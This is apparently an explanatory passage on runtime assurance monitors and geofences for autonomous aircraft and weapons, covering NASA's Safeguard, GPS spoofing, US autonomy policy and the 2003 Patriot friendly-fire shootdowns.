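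Engineers limited the software with a monitor on the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft can handle. They set the monitor's limits tighter than the aircraft's real ones, such as its maximum speed. Castrejon quotes Kerianne Hobbs, the lead author of the runtime assurance tutorial, calling this a "sandbox". If the software leaves the sandbox, control passes to a human pilot, who still has some margin to recover. The pilot needs it because people take longer to react than the fraction of a second that Auto GCAS leaves.

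According to DARPA, the teams made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. As with any filter of this kind, the teams did not need to verify the monitor again after each change.

In September 2023 the X-62A's AI software flew against a human pilot in an F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet nose to nose, at up to 1,200 miles an hour. These details come from *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, published by MiGFlug, a company that sells fighter-jet rides. MiGFlug also reports a total of over 60 flights by early 2026 and says the safety pilots never had to use their disengage switch.

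That record is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the 60 flights had been independent trials of the same software, the 95% upper bound on the chance of needing the switch would be about 5% per flight. The flights tested many different versions, so even that bound is too optimistic. An unused switch also doesn't prove that the software always stayed in its sandbox, since the monitor can hand over control without anyone using the switch.

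The tests have since moved closer to combat. In 2024 US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while Shield AI's software flew it in a mock dogfight. Defense One (2026) mentions that flight in its report on Have Remy, a project in which AI on the aircraft evaded a simulated missile. In August 2026 Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights. The software used targeting information from an operational sensor. Integrating it with the aircraft and testing it on the ground took three months, according to AIN's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026).

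### Uncrewed aircraft have no pilot to fall back on

The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed combat aircraft alongside its crewed fighters. In a 2025 exercise in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two semi-autonomous XQ-58A Valkyries (Hodges, 2025, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). General Atomics' YFQ-42A, a prototype for the same role, first flew in August 2025.

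Uncrewed aircraft have no pilot on board to take control, and an enemy may jam the link to a remote operator. The backup therefore has to be onboard software, which might fly a holding pattern or return to base. The United States and Japan are developing runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft in a joint project, SAMURAI, which the Royal Australian Air Force summarises for its personnel.

This kind of backup depends on a correct description of the aircraft. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California, and a review by the Air Force and the manufacturer blamed the autopilot for miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Both affect how quickly an aircraft can turn or climb. A monitor that used the same wrong figures would have been wrong about which states the aircraft could recover from, as the car's monitor was on the wet road.

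Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a "trust gap" that slows such projects, because nobody trusts an untested system enough to give it the tests that would earn trust. For spacecraft, they propose combining stages of increasingly realistic ground tests with runtime assurance in orbit. Each stage tests how the software's decisions play out over time, since a program that runs without errors on the flight computer may still steer badly. They also add a "watchdog" that monitors the inside of the neural network for signs of declining performance.

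The framework covers how the software reasons and acts, but leaves the verification of sensing and perception to future work. This is a reasonable place to start for a spacecraft that adjusts its own orientation. In an autonomous weapon, however, perception includes deciding whether an object is a tank or a tractor, so the framework omits the part most likely to cause a wrongful engagement.

### What aviation standards ask of a monitor

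ASTM International, which publishes industry standards, issued its first standard on runtime assurance for aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the thinking behind the revision. NASA's preliminary recommendations came later, from Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, who want a monitor to be simpler than the system it watches, harmless to it and open to verification. The main requirements are:

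- **Level of assurance.** The monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the standard that the complex function's job calls for. If its failure could destroy the aircraft, the trusted parts need the highest level.
- **Coverage of operating conditions.** Wherever the complex function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Designers must fill any gap or forbid operation there.
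- **Trusted inputs.** The system must validate data before the monitor relies on it.
- **Independence.** Conditions that make the main system fail must not also disable the monitor or the backup. The F-16 crash in South Korea shows how hard this is when everything shares one electrical supply.
- **Requirements from the whole system.** Brat and Pai want the monitor's specification to come from system-level requirements and safety analyses, with domain experts validating those requirements. This closely matches Littlewood and Rushby's advice to take monitored properties from the safety case.

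ASTM's standard supports using complex functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process, although it warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai, by contrast, hold that a monitor never removes the obligation to assure the system it monitors.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound, *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>, supports NASA's position. If nobody has assessed the complex component, the only safe value for *P*<sub>A</sub> is 1, and the bound reduces to *P*<sub>B</sub>, the monitor's probability of imperfection.

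If an armed force applied ASTM's rule on coverage to targeting, misbehaviour would include choosing a person whom the weapon may not attack. No simple monitor can detect this reliably, so the rule would forbid operating the weapon wherever such people might be present. The standard concerns the safe behaviour of aircraft, so it does not require this reading.

The monitors on the F-16 and the X-62A can keep an aircraft above the ground and within its flight envelope, and Hobbs hopes to add geofencing, which would keep it inside an area on a map. During an intercept like those of August 2026, the envelope monitor would make the same checks whether the target was an enemy bomber or an airliner. If the software chose the airliner and flew well, the monitor would not intervene. Its coverage of wrongful engagements is essentially zero, so their probability remains *P*<sub>A</sub>, the targeting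 software's failure rate, even if the monitor works perfectly.

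## Geofences that limit where and when a weapon may strike

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that software enforces. It can keep a weapon's mistakes inside an area that a commander has approved, but it cannot distinguish a farmer from a soldier. The check needs only geometry and a clock, so engineers have a realistic chance of proving it correct.

On a weapon, the monitor would allow a release only if three conditions were met:

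1. The predicted impact point is inside the permitted area and at least a set margin from its edge.
2. The impact point is at least the same margin away from every protected zone, such as the grounds of a hospital.
3. The weapon will strike before the deadline.

The monitor has to test the impact point because a drone inside the area can still fire at something outside it. If the monitor lacks the data to test any one of the conditions, it should block the release.

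### How NASA's independent geofence works

NASA has built and flown Safeguard, a geofence for civilian drones that makes similar checks on the drone's own position. Its main purpose is to stop "fly-aways", such as a 2010 incident in which a US Navy helicopter drone stopped responding to commands and entered protected airspace around Washington.

Many commercial drones have a geofence, but it usually shares the autopilot's computer and sensors, so one fault can disable both the geofence and the autopilot. In *Safeguard*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe a separate unit with its own position sensors. It uses the simplex architecture, as Auto GCAS does on the F-16.

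Before a flight, the operator loads one polygon that the drone must stay inside and any number of polygons that it must stay out of. Safeguard then calculates how far the drone could travel if its motors lost power now, and sets a "terminate" line that distance from the true boundary and a "warning" line further away. Both lines move as the drone's speed changes.

When the drone reaches the warning line, Safeguard signals the autopilot to turn back. If the drone still reaches the terminate line, Safeguard treats the autopilot as failed and triggers a separate mechanism, which might cut power to the motors or open a parachute.

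### What NASA proved and what it assumed

The central calculation determines whether a point is inside a polygon. One method counts how many times the polygon winds around the point. The program divides the map into four quadrants centred on the point, then follows the polygon's edges anticlockwise. An edge scores +1 if it moves one quadrant anticlockwise, −1 if it moves one clockwise and 0 if it stays in the same quadrant. An edge between opposite quadrants scores +2 if it passes the point anticlockwise and −2 if it passes clockwise.

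If the total is zero, the point is outside. A square drawn around the point adds +1 four times, for a total of 4. A square directly above the point adds +1 where its top edge crosses the vertical axis and −1 where its bottom edge crosses back, for a total of 0.

Safeguard uses this method and a second one called ray casting, which draws a line from the point and checks which edges it crosses. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues report in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that they proved many of the core functions correct, including the one that decides whether a line crosses an edge. They did not prove the whole ray-casting method correct. A full proof would probably require the Jordan curve theorem, which sounds obvious but is hard to prove. It states that a closed loop that never crosses itself divides a flat surface into an inside and an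 outside.

Their proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Dill and colleagues therefore tested the finished code on 500 polygons, using 200 points for each. Wherever the code and the exact specification disagreed, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge, where a safety margin would make the error harmless. The 100,000 tests covered only 500 shapes, so they gave 500 chances to find a fault that depends on an unusual shape.

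Rounding may be a bigger problem than these tests suggest. In *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues found a point well away from an edge for which rounding gave that edge the wrong score. Researchers have conjectured that errors on different edges cancel out when the point is far from the boundary, but Moscato and colleagues knew of no proof, so a margin around the polygon isn't a proven fix.

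Their solution changes the program's comparisons. Suppose the program must test whether a number *x* is negative, and rounding could have changed *x* by at most *e*. The new program answers "yes" only if *x* < −*e* and "no" only if *x* ≥ *e*. Otherwise it returns a warning. Moscato and colleagues used a proof tool to verify that whenever the new program answers "yes" or "no", the answer matches exact arithmetic. On a weapon, a warning would block the release.

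This closes one of the gaps that Rushby identified in verified software, the one between a proven algorithm and running code. Moscato and colleagues still assume that a winding total of zero means "outside". They had verified only that this test agrees with another algorithm.

Motion adds another assumption, because an aircraft keeps moving between checks. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues treat the main controller as a black box and prove that a drone stays safe. In one example, an aircraft must stay inside a circular area and turns back when it leaves a smaller inner circle. The proof assumes that the aircraft never exceeds a stated speed and that the time between checks never exceeds a stated limit. In another example, one drone follows another, and working through the proof revealed that the design needed a limit on the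 time between checks. With speeds between 5 and 25 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, that limit would be five seconds.

### What the flight tests showed

Young and colleagues first flew a drone back and forth across a boundary with Safeguard recording but unable to intervene. They found no false alarms or missed detections. They then sent a drone at 8 metres per second towards a no-fly zone above a road junction. Safeguard warned the autopilot, which turned back and tried again, turning back three times in all. In a second test, the autopilot ignored the warning, as it might after a failure, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the zone.

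*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 more flights totaling four hours. On two of them, Safeguard triggered a small explosive cutter that severed the wire powering the motors.

One of these flights tested Safeguard more realistically than the team had planned. The drone was supposed to search an area and then fly towards the boundary, but it suddenly climbed when the pilot switched on the automatic controls. It then tried to land and drifted downwind towards the boundary. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

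The two drones landed 6.1 and 3.1 metres beyond where a simple calculation had predicted, carried by wind and by lift from propellers that were still slowing down. From these results, the team estimated that a drone flying downwind at about 5 metres per second, 30 metres up in a 15-knot wind, would travel about 21 metres horizontally as it fell. The simple calculation gave about 12 metres.

Eight other flights triggered the cut-off with only a light or a spare wire connected. Even if all ten had been independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure would be about 26%. The proofs and the physics of falling objects are much better evidence that Safeguard works than the flights, which were most useful for correcting the assumptions about the fall. NASA has since flown other safety functions that run independently of the autopilot (Ancel et al., 2024).

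### How large a margin a weapon needs

For a weapon, the margin must cover everything that could carry harm beyond the predicted impact point. A simple version adds four distances:

*m* = *v* × *t* + navigation error + miss distance + lethal radius

Here *v* is the weapon's speed and *t* is the delay between measuring its position and acting on the measurement. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second and its monitor takes half a second to act, so the drone covers 25 metres. Its navigation may be wrong by 30 metres, its munition may land 10 metres from the aim point, and the blast and fragments can kill within 60 metres. The margin is then 25 + 30 + 10 + 60, or 125 metres.

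A margin of this size takes up much of a small area:

| Side of the permitted square | Side of the square where the monitor allows impacts | Share of the area left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 750 m | 56% |
| 500 m | 250 m | 25% |
| 300 m | 50 m | 3% |
| 250 m | None | 0% |

Commanders would have a reason to reduce the margin or draw larger areas to compensate for it. Engineers often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the first three distances, this gives about 40 metres instead of 65, and a margin of about 100 metres. But the delay is not a random error, and an enemy who interferes with navigation can push the navigation error in the worst direction, so adding the distances is safer.

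Each figure must also be a true upper limit for the monitor to be perfect. If the navigation error is within 30 metres only 95% of the time, the monitor could allow a strike too close to the edge the other 5% of the time. The lethal radius is especially unlikely to be a true upper limit, because a few fragments usually fly much further than the distance at which most people are in danger.

### What an abort can do after release

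Cutting the power is a reasonable last resort for a civilian drone over an empty field. But an armed drone may explode when it crashes, so a monitor on a weapon needs a different last resort.

Once an unguided bomb is released, the monitor cannot change where it lands. A bomb dropped from 3,000 metres takes about 25 seconds to reach the ground, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel about 350 metres. The monitor must check the deadline against the time of impact, and it cannot account for an ambulance that drives into the area while the bomb is falling.

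A guided weapon can turn away during only part of its descent. Suppose a drone dives vertically at 50 metres per second and can turn with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. Its turning circle has a radius of *v*²/*a*, or 125 metres. If the turn starts half a second after the monitor commands it, the drone needs 150 metres of height to level out. If the command comes below that height, the drone will hit the ground.

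If the fuze allows it, the monitor could still disarm the warhead so that the drone hits without exploding. A drone that weighs several kilograms can kill someone even then, but it endangers far fewer people. Before each attack, the designers of a guided weapon could also choose a safe place for it to crash. The monitor would have to check this place too, because a weapon that turns away from a hospital could otherwise crash into a school.

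### A false position moves the whole fence

All these checks depend on a position that the monitor receives. If the satellite receiver reports that a drone is 1 kilometre east of its true position, the real impact point is 1 kilometre west of the one the monitor tests. The monitor therefore enforces a boundary 1 kilometre west of the intended one, even though its map is unchanged.

If the permitted area is a square with 1-kilometre sides running north–south and east–west, the shifted area does not overlap it, so every strike the monitor allows will land outside the area the commander approved. The 125-metre margin included only 30 metres for navigation error. The monitor has still worked as the engineers proved it would, because the proof was about the reported position.

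The same receiver may also guide the drone and help the targeting software calculate where objects are. In that case, the false position causes errors in both the weapon and its monitor, so it is a shared cause in Littlewood and Rushby's formula. Improving the monitor's code cannot reduce this risk.

Wars have produced many such errors. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). According to Ukrainian assessments that became public in 2024, fewer than 10% of GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets after Russian forces learned to jam them. Later that year, Ukraine used electronic warfare to send Russian attack drones off course, and some flew into Belarus. Spoofing that researchers traced to Israel made phones and airliners more than 100 kilometres from Beirut show their location as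 the city's airport.

Jamming is generally less dangerous than spoofing for a weapon with a geofence, because the monitor can detect that it has no signal and block the release, whereas a convincing false signal gives it no warning.

### What independent navigation adds

Young and colleagues argue that drones cannot rely on ordinary satellite receivers for safety-critical tasks, partly because the signals can be jammed. They gave Safeguard an optional second positioning system that uses a network of small ground transmitters. That works on a test range, but an armed force usually can't install transmitters around a target in enemy territory.

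The unit in the 2020 tests used two sources of GPS data and cut the power if either failed or if they differed too much. This protects against a broken receiver but offers less protection against spoofing, because two receivers on the same drone may pick up the same false signal and give the same wrong position.

An inertial unit, which measures acceleration and turning, needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time. A constant error of *b* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

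A monitor that compared the satellite and inertial positions would detect a 1-kilometre jump in the satellite position in the first minute. It might miss a spoofer moving that position slowly at first and then gradually faster, by less than 18 metres in the first minute but almost 1,800 metres after ten, because the disagreement could stay within the inertial unit's error throughout. Many navigation systems also use satellite data to correct the inertial unit, so the false signal could corrupt both.

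A camera can check the weapon's position by comparing the ground with stored images, and radio jamming does not affect it. It works badly over water, snow and streets reduced to rubble, and its matching software is often machine-learned and therefore hard to prove correct. The monitor can still use this software safely if the software can only block a release. A camera error could then wrongly block a release or miss a spoofed position, but it could not permit a strike that the other checks would block.

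Requiring independent sources to agree makes the geofence safer but the weapon less useful, because where jamming is constant, the monitor may block nearly every attack. Soldiers would then have the same reason to switch it off that F-16 pilots had after a false fly-up.

The deadline is much easier to protect than the boundary. Satellite signals also carry the time, so a spoofer might shift both, but a monitor can protect the deadline by using its own clock. A cheap quartz clock with an error of ten parts per million drifts by less than a second a day.

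### Protected-site lists and the Belgrade embassy

Armed forces keep lists of places they should not attack, such as hospitals, embassies and places of worship. A monitor could treat each entry as an exclusion zone, with the same margin that it uses at the edge of the permitted area. A margin of 125 metres around a point covers almost 5 hectares, so in a city with many protected sites, the zones could rule out strikes in most of the centre.

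A geofence's protection depends on the data in its list. Dill and colleagues adopt an aviation standard that calls for evidence of seven qualities in map data. These include accuracy, completeness, timeliness (whether the data still apply when used) and assurance level, which concerns whether storage or transmission has corrupted the data. Software can check for corruption by comparing the file with its original, but it cannot detect from the file alone that an entry is out of date, for example because a hospital moved last year.

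On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 other people. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that an officer had estimated the agency's location from street numbers on nearby roads and picked the wrong building.

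A check against protected sites should have caught the mistake, but the databases still placed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The bombs landed where the crew aimed them. On the American account, a perfect monitor with the same data would have allowed the strike, because its exclusion zone would have surrounded the old embassy. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

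This kind of failure is worse than the share of wrong entries on a list might suggest. Suppose a list gives the correct location of 95% of protected sites and a perfect monitor enforces it. The monitor will block every mistaken attack on those sites, so any that get through will hit the other 5%. If the outdated maps behind the list also mislead the people or software that choose targets, the sites in that 5% may be more likely than others to be attacked.

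Better data would prevent some of these strikes. The monitor could reject a list older than a set number of days, and a second organisation could compare the list with recent satellite images. Neither measure would protect a family sheltering in a warehouse or a moving aid convoy. Safeguard requires operators to load all its zones before take-off. A weapon could receive updates in flight, but its monitor would then depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it would have to verify that each update was genuine.

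### The American rule on time and area

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires enough testing, training and other measures to give confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area that match what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.

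A geofence with a deadline carries out this rule almost literally. Jamming may prevent the weapon from contacting its operator, so it would often have to end the attack. The directive also requires confidence that weapons will work against enemies who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. A geofence that relies only on GPS would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The clause sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intends a weapon to search for and strike targets across 10,000 square kilometres for two days can satisfy it with a geofence that covers that area for that time.

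Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The memorandum's aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, or whether a new version would keep the clause on time and area.

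In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. Definitions affect geofences because they determine which weapons have to follow the clause.

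In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to Arms Control Today, the bill would require autonomous weapons to have a means of intervention or termination and a fail-safe that allows manual control. It would also require records of how the weapons selected targets, and a central database of failures and near misses, which could help reveal faults in geofences. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

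### The Geneva talks and the case for going further

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the expert group preparing the talks agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operations. Later drafts of the group's text kept similar limits. A monitor can enforce the limits on duration and area with a clock and a map, and it could limit scale by counting releases. To enforce the limit on target types, it would have to recognise the targets.

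On 21 November 2026 the treaty's 128 member states agreed to spend the next two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained that some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

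Limits on time and area let a human judge the attack in advance, which is the best argument for relying on them. A commander who approves 1 square kilometre of open desert for ten minutes can examine recent images and be fairly sure who is there. The weapon then needs to distinguish very little, and a verified geofence makes the commander's assumption about where it will strike much more dependable. The United States has also long argued that the existing law of war governs these weapons, so commanders can choose suitable limits for each attack without a new treaty.

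This case weakens as the area and the time grow. A car at 60 kilometres an hour crosses an area 1 kilometre wide in a minute, so images taken half an hour before an attack are a poor guide to the traffic on a road. When the geofence covers a whole town for a whole day, the commander cannot know who will be inside, and the decision about whom to attack passes to the targeting software. The geofence will not stop a wrongful attack inside the permitted area.

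The International Committee of the Red Cross therefore wants more than limits on time and area. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. It would allow the others to strike only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the coalition Stop Killer Robots, told AFP that armed forces are already using these weapons and that delaying binding rules puts civilians at risk.

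A binding limit on area and duration would be worth having even without a ban, if it kept the area small enough and the time short enough for a commander to know who was inside. Inspectors would struggle to verify the limit, because an operator can replace a small polygon with a large one in seconds without changing how the weapon looks. Tamper-resistant records of each mission's boundary would help, but states would have to let outsiders read them.

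## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A weapon operating inside a permitted area still has to tell one target from another. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews who believed they were firing at missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. These mistakes happened in the air, where telling targets apart looks easier than on the ground because a radar can measure an object's speed, height and path, and missiles generally fly differently from aeroplanes.

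Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it, which makes Patriot an autonomous weapon.

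### A Tornado that flew like a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The pilot began to descend towards the base. A Patriot battery that was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles tracked the aircraft.
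2. The descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The display showed one coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent the aircraft a friend-or-foe query and received no reply.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

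Both men on board died instantly.

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a battery or aircraft transmits a coded query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft should send back the right reply. The battery could use Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded its equipment with the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that every coalition aircraft used.

The Tornado's groundcrew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any queries during the mission. Its power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The crew did not follow the procedure for returning without IFF because they did not know they needed to.

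The board also criticised the missile criteria as "very broad" because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

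The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

US Central Command's investigation blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss. The British evidence supports a combination of causes, since the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot even with the broad criteria and the hurried crew.

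### An F/A-18 and a missile that may not have existed

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a check, apparently because they wanted a second look before each shot. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. Patriot batteries near Karbala were protecting American troops against threatened chemical attacks. CNA, a research organisation that analyses military operations, reports that an E-3 radar aircraft was tracking the jets and had identified them as friendly (CNA, 2018). The Patriot system was also tracking them, but listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the E-3's.

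One battery then reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.

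The officer directing the batteries gave the order to bring launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired within a few seconds and killed one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White. (Central Command's summary says instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.)

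The standby rule failed because moving a launcher to "ready" both prepared it to fire and removed the last barrier to firing. A monitor's veto needs a separate control, so that nobody can remove it as a side effect of another action.

Accounts also differ on what the radars detected. In CNA's version, Patriot misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's, radar interference created a false missile track. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how Patriot radars close to each other can produce "ghost tracks" that look like ballistic missiles when their pulses interfere while following the same aircraft. This would explain why two batteries made the same unusual mistake within seconds, although Central Command's summary gave no cause.

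### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so they had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If units wrongly fired in only one in a million of these observations, two million observations would produce two shootdowns on average.

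The board identified three main shortfalls:

- Mode 4 performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
- The communication links and the means of matching tracks from different sensors were largely missing, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust its software. This suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

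It recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the shared picture of the airspace and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination over airspace and more research into transponder failures. The commander who reviewed it added that every aircraft should exchange an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should cover every kind of transponder failure.

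Hawley traces Patriot's poor fit for the war to the origin of its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where misclassification is much more likely. According to *Machine Failing*, operational tests had already revealed the danger of confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the problem or covered it in operators' training.

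That study counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. In the third, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft. Hawley leaves this incident out and counts two in 11.

### Testing three simple monitors against the two shots

Suppose that a perfect monitor had stood between Patriot's software and its launchers. The result would have depended on what the monitor checked:

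| The monitor allows a shot only if | Tornado | F/A-18 | Cost against real missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is heading for the defended area | Allowed | Allowed | Low |
| No friendly IFF reply arrives | Allowed | Probably allowed | Low |
| A different kind of sensor confirms a missile | Blocked | Probably blocked | Very high for a battery without data links |

**Area limit.** Patriot batteries already applied a check like this. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson who said batteries had not fired at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land. The check does little harm when the prediction is right, and it saves interceptors. But it would have allowed both shootdowns, because the supposed anti-radiation missile was coming straight at the battery and the supposed ballistic missile had a predicted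 impact point inside the defended area.

A monitor could instead have blocked shots at anything inside a return corridor. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its base, so a corridor along its route would probably have saved it if the isolated battery had received the map. CNA lists the lack of corridors among the missed opportunities to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. A corridor is less certain to have saved that jet, because a ghost track might have appeared outside the corridor even if the jet was inside it. An enemy who discovered a corridor could also send low-flying missiles along it.

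A monitor can use friend-or-foe replies only to block a shot when a friendly reply arrives. If it required a reply before every shot, it would block every shot at a real missile, because missiles do not carry friendly transponders. The Tornado sent no reply. Patriot listed the F/A-18s as unknown, which suggests that it had no usable reply from them either, and a query aimed at a ghost track might not have reached a transponder.

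A missing transponder reply is weak evidence of an enemy when friendly aircraft are so common. If transponders failed to reply on 1% of the 41,000 sorties, 410 flights would have been silent, or about 46 for each of the nine missiles. Based on silence alone, a missile would be as likely as a friendly aircraft only if transponders failed on about 1 flight in 4,600. The check is still useful because it protects aircraft whose transponders work. Loading the Mode 1 codes would have given the battery a second chance to get a reply, but it might not have saved the Tornado if the power failure had silenced the whole transponder.

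The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link, so a monitor that required independent confirmation from another sensor would have blocked the shot by default. With a working link, the other sensors would probably have shown an aircraft.

Whether a monitor would have blocked the shot at the F/A-18 depends on what it counted as independent confirmation. A monitor that accepted a second Patriot radar would have allowed the shot, because two batteries were tracking a missile. If interference between the batteries created that ghost track, both readings had the same cause, and the second added almost no evidence. A monitor that required a different kind of sensor to detect the missile would probably have blocked the shot, since the E-3 was reporting friendly jets.

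The same rule would have stopped isolated batteries from firing at real missiles. The E-3 is designed mainly to watch aircraft, so it might also have failed to confirm a ballistic missile. Other sensors observed eight of the nine engagements well enough for the Defense Science Board to count them as successes afterwards. Confirming most of the real missiles may therefore have been technically possible, but the data would have had to reach the battery in time for it to fire.

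A cheaper design, in which a second computer repeats the classification from the same radar track, would have approved both shots. A ghost track would have looked the same to both computers. The Tornado met every criterion for a missile, so even a perfect implementation of those criteria would have misclassified it again. Flight 903's display computers also correctly applied flawed criteria.

Changing the rule would have been more useful. Criteria based on Iraq's own missiles might have excluded the Tornado, at the risk of missing a type that intelligence officers did not know Iraq had. A required delay before firing might also have saved the Tornado, because its path was about to change. But the delay would have used up part of the one minute the battery had to respond to a real anti-radiation missile.

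### When holding fire costs lives

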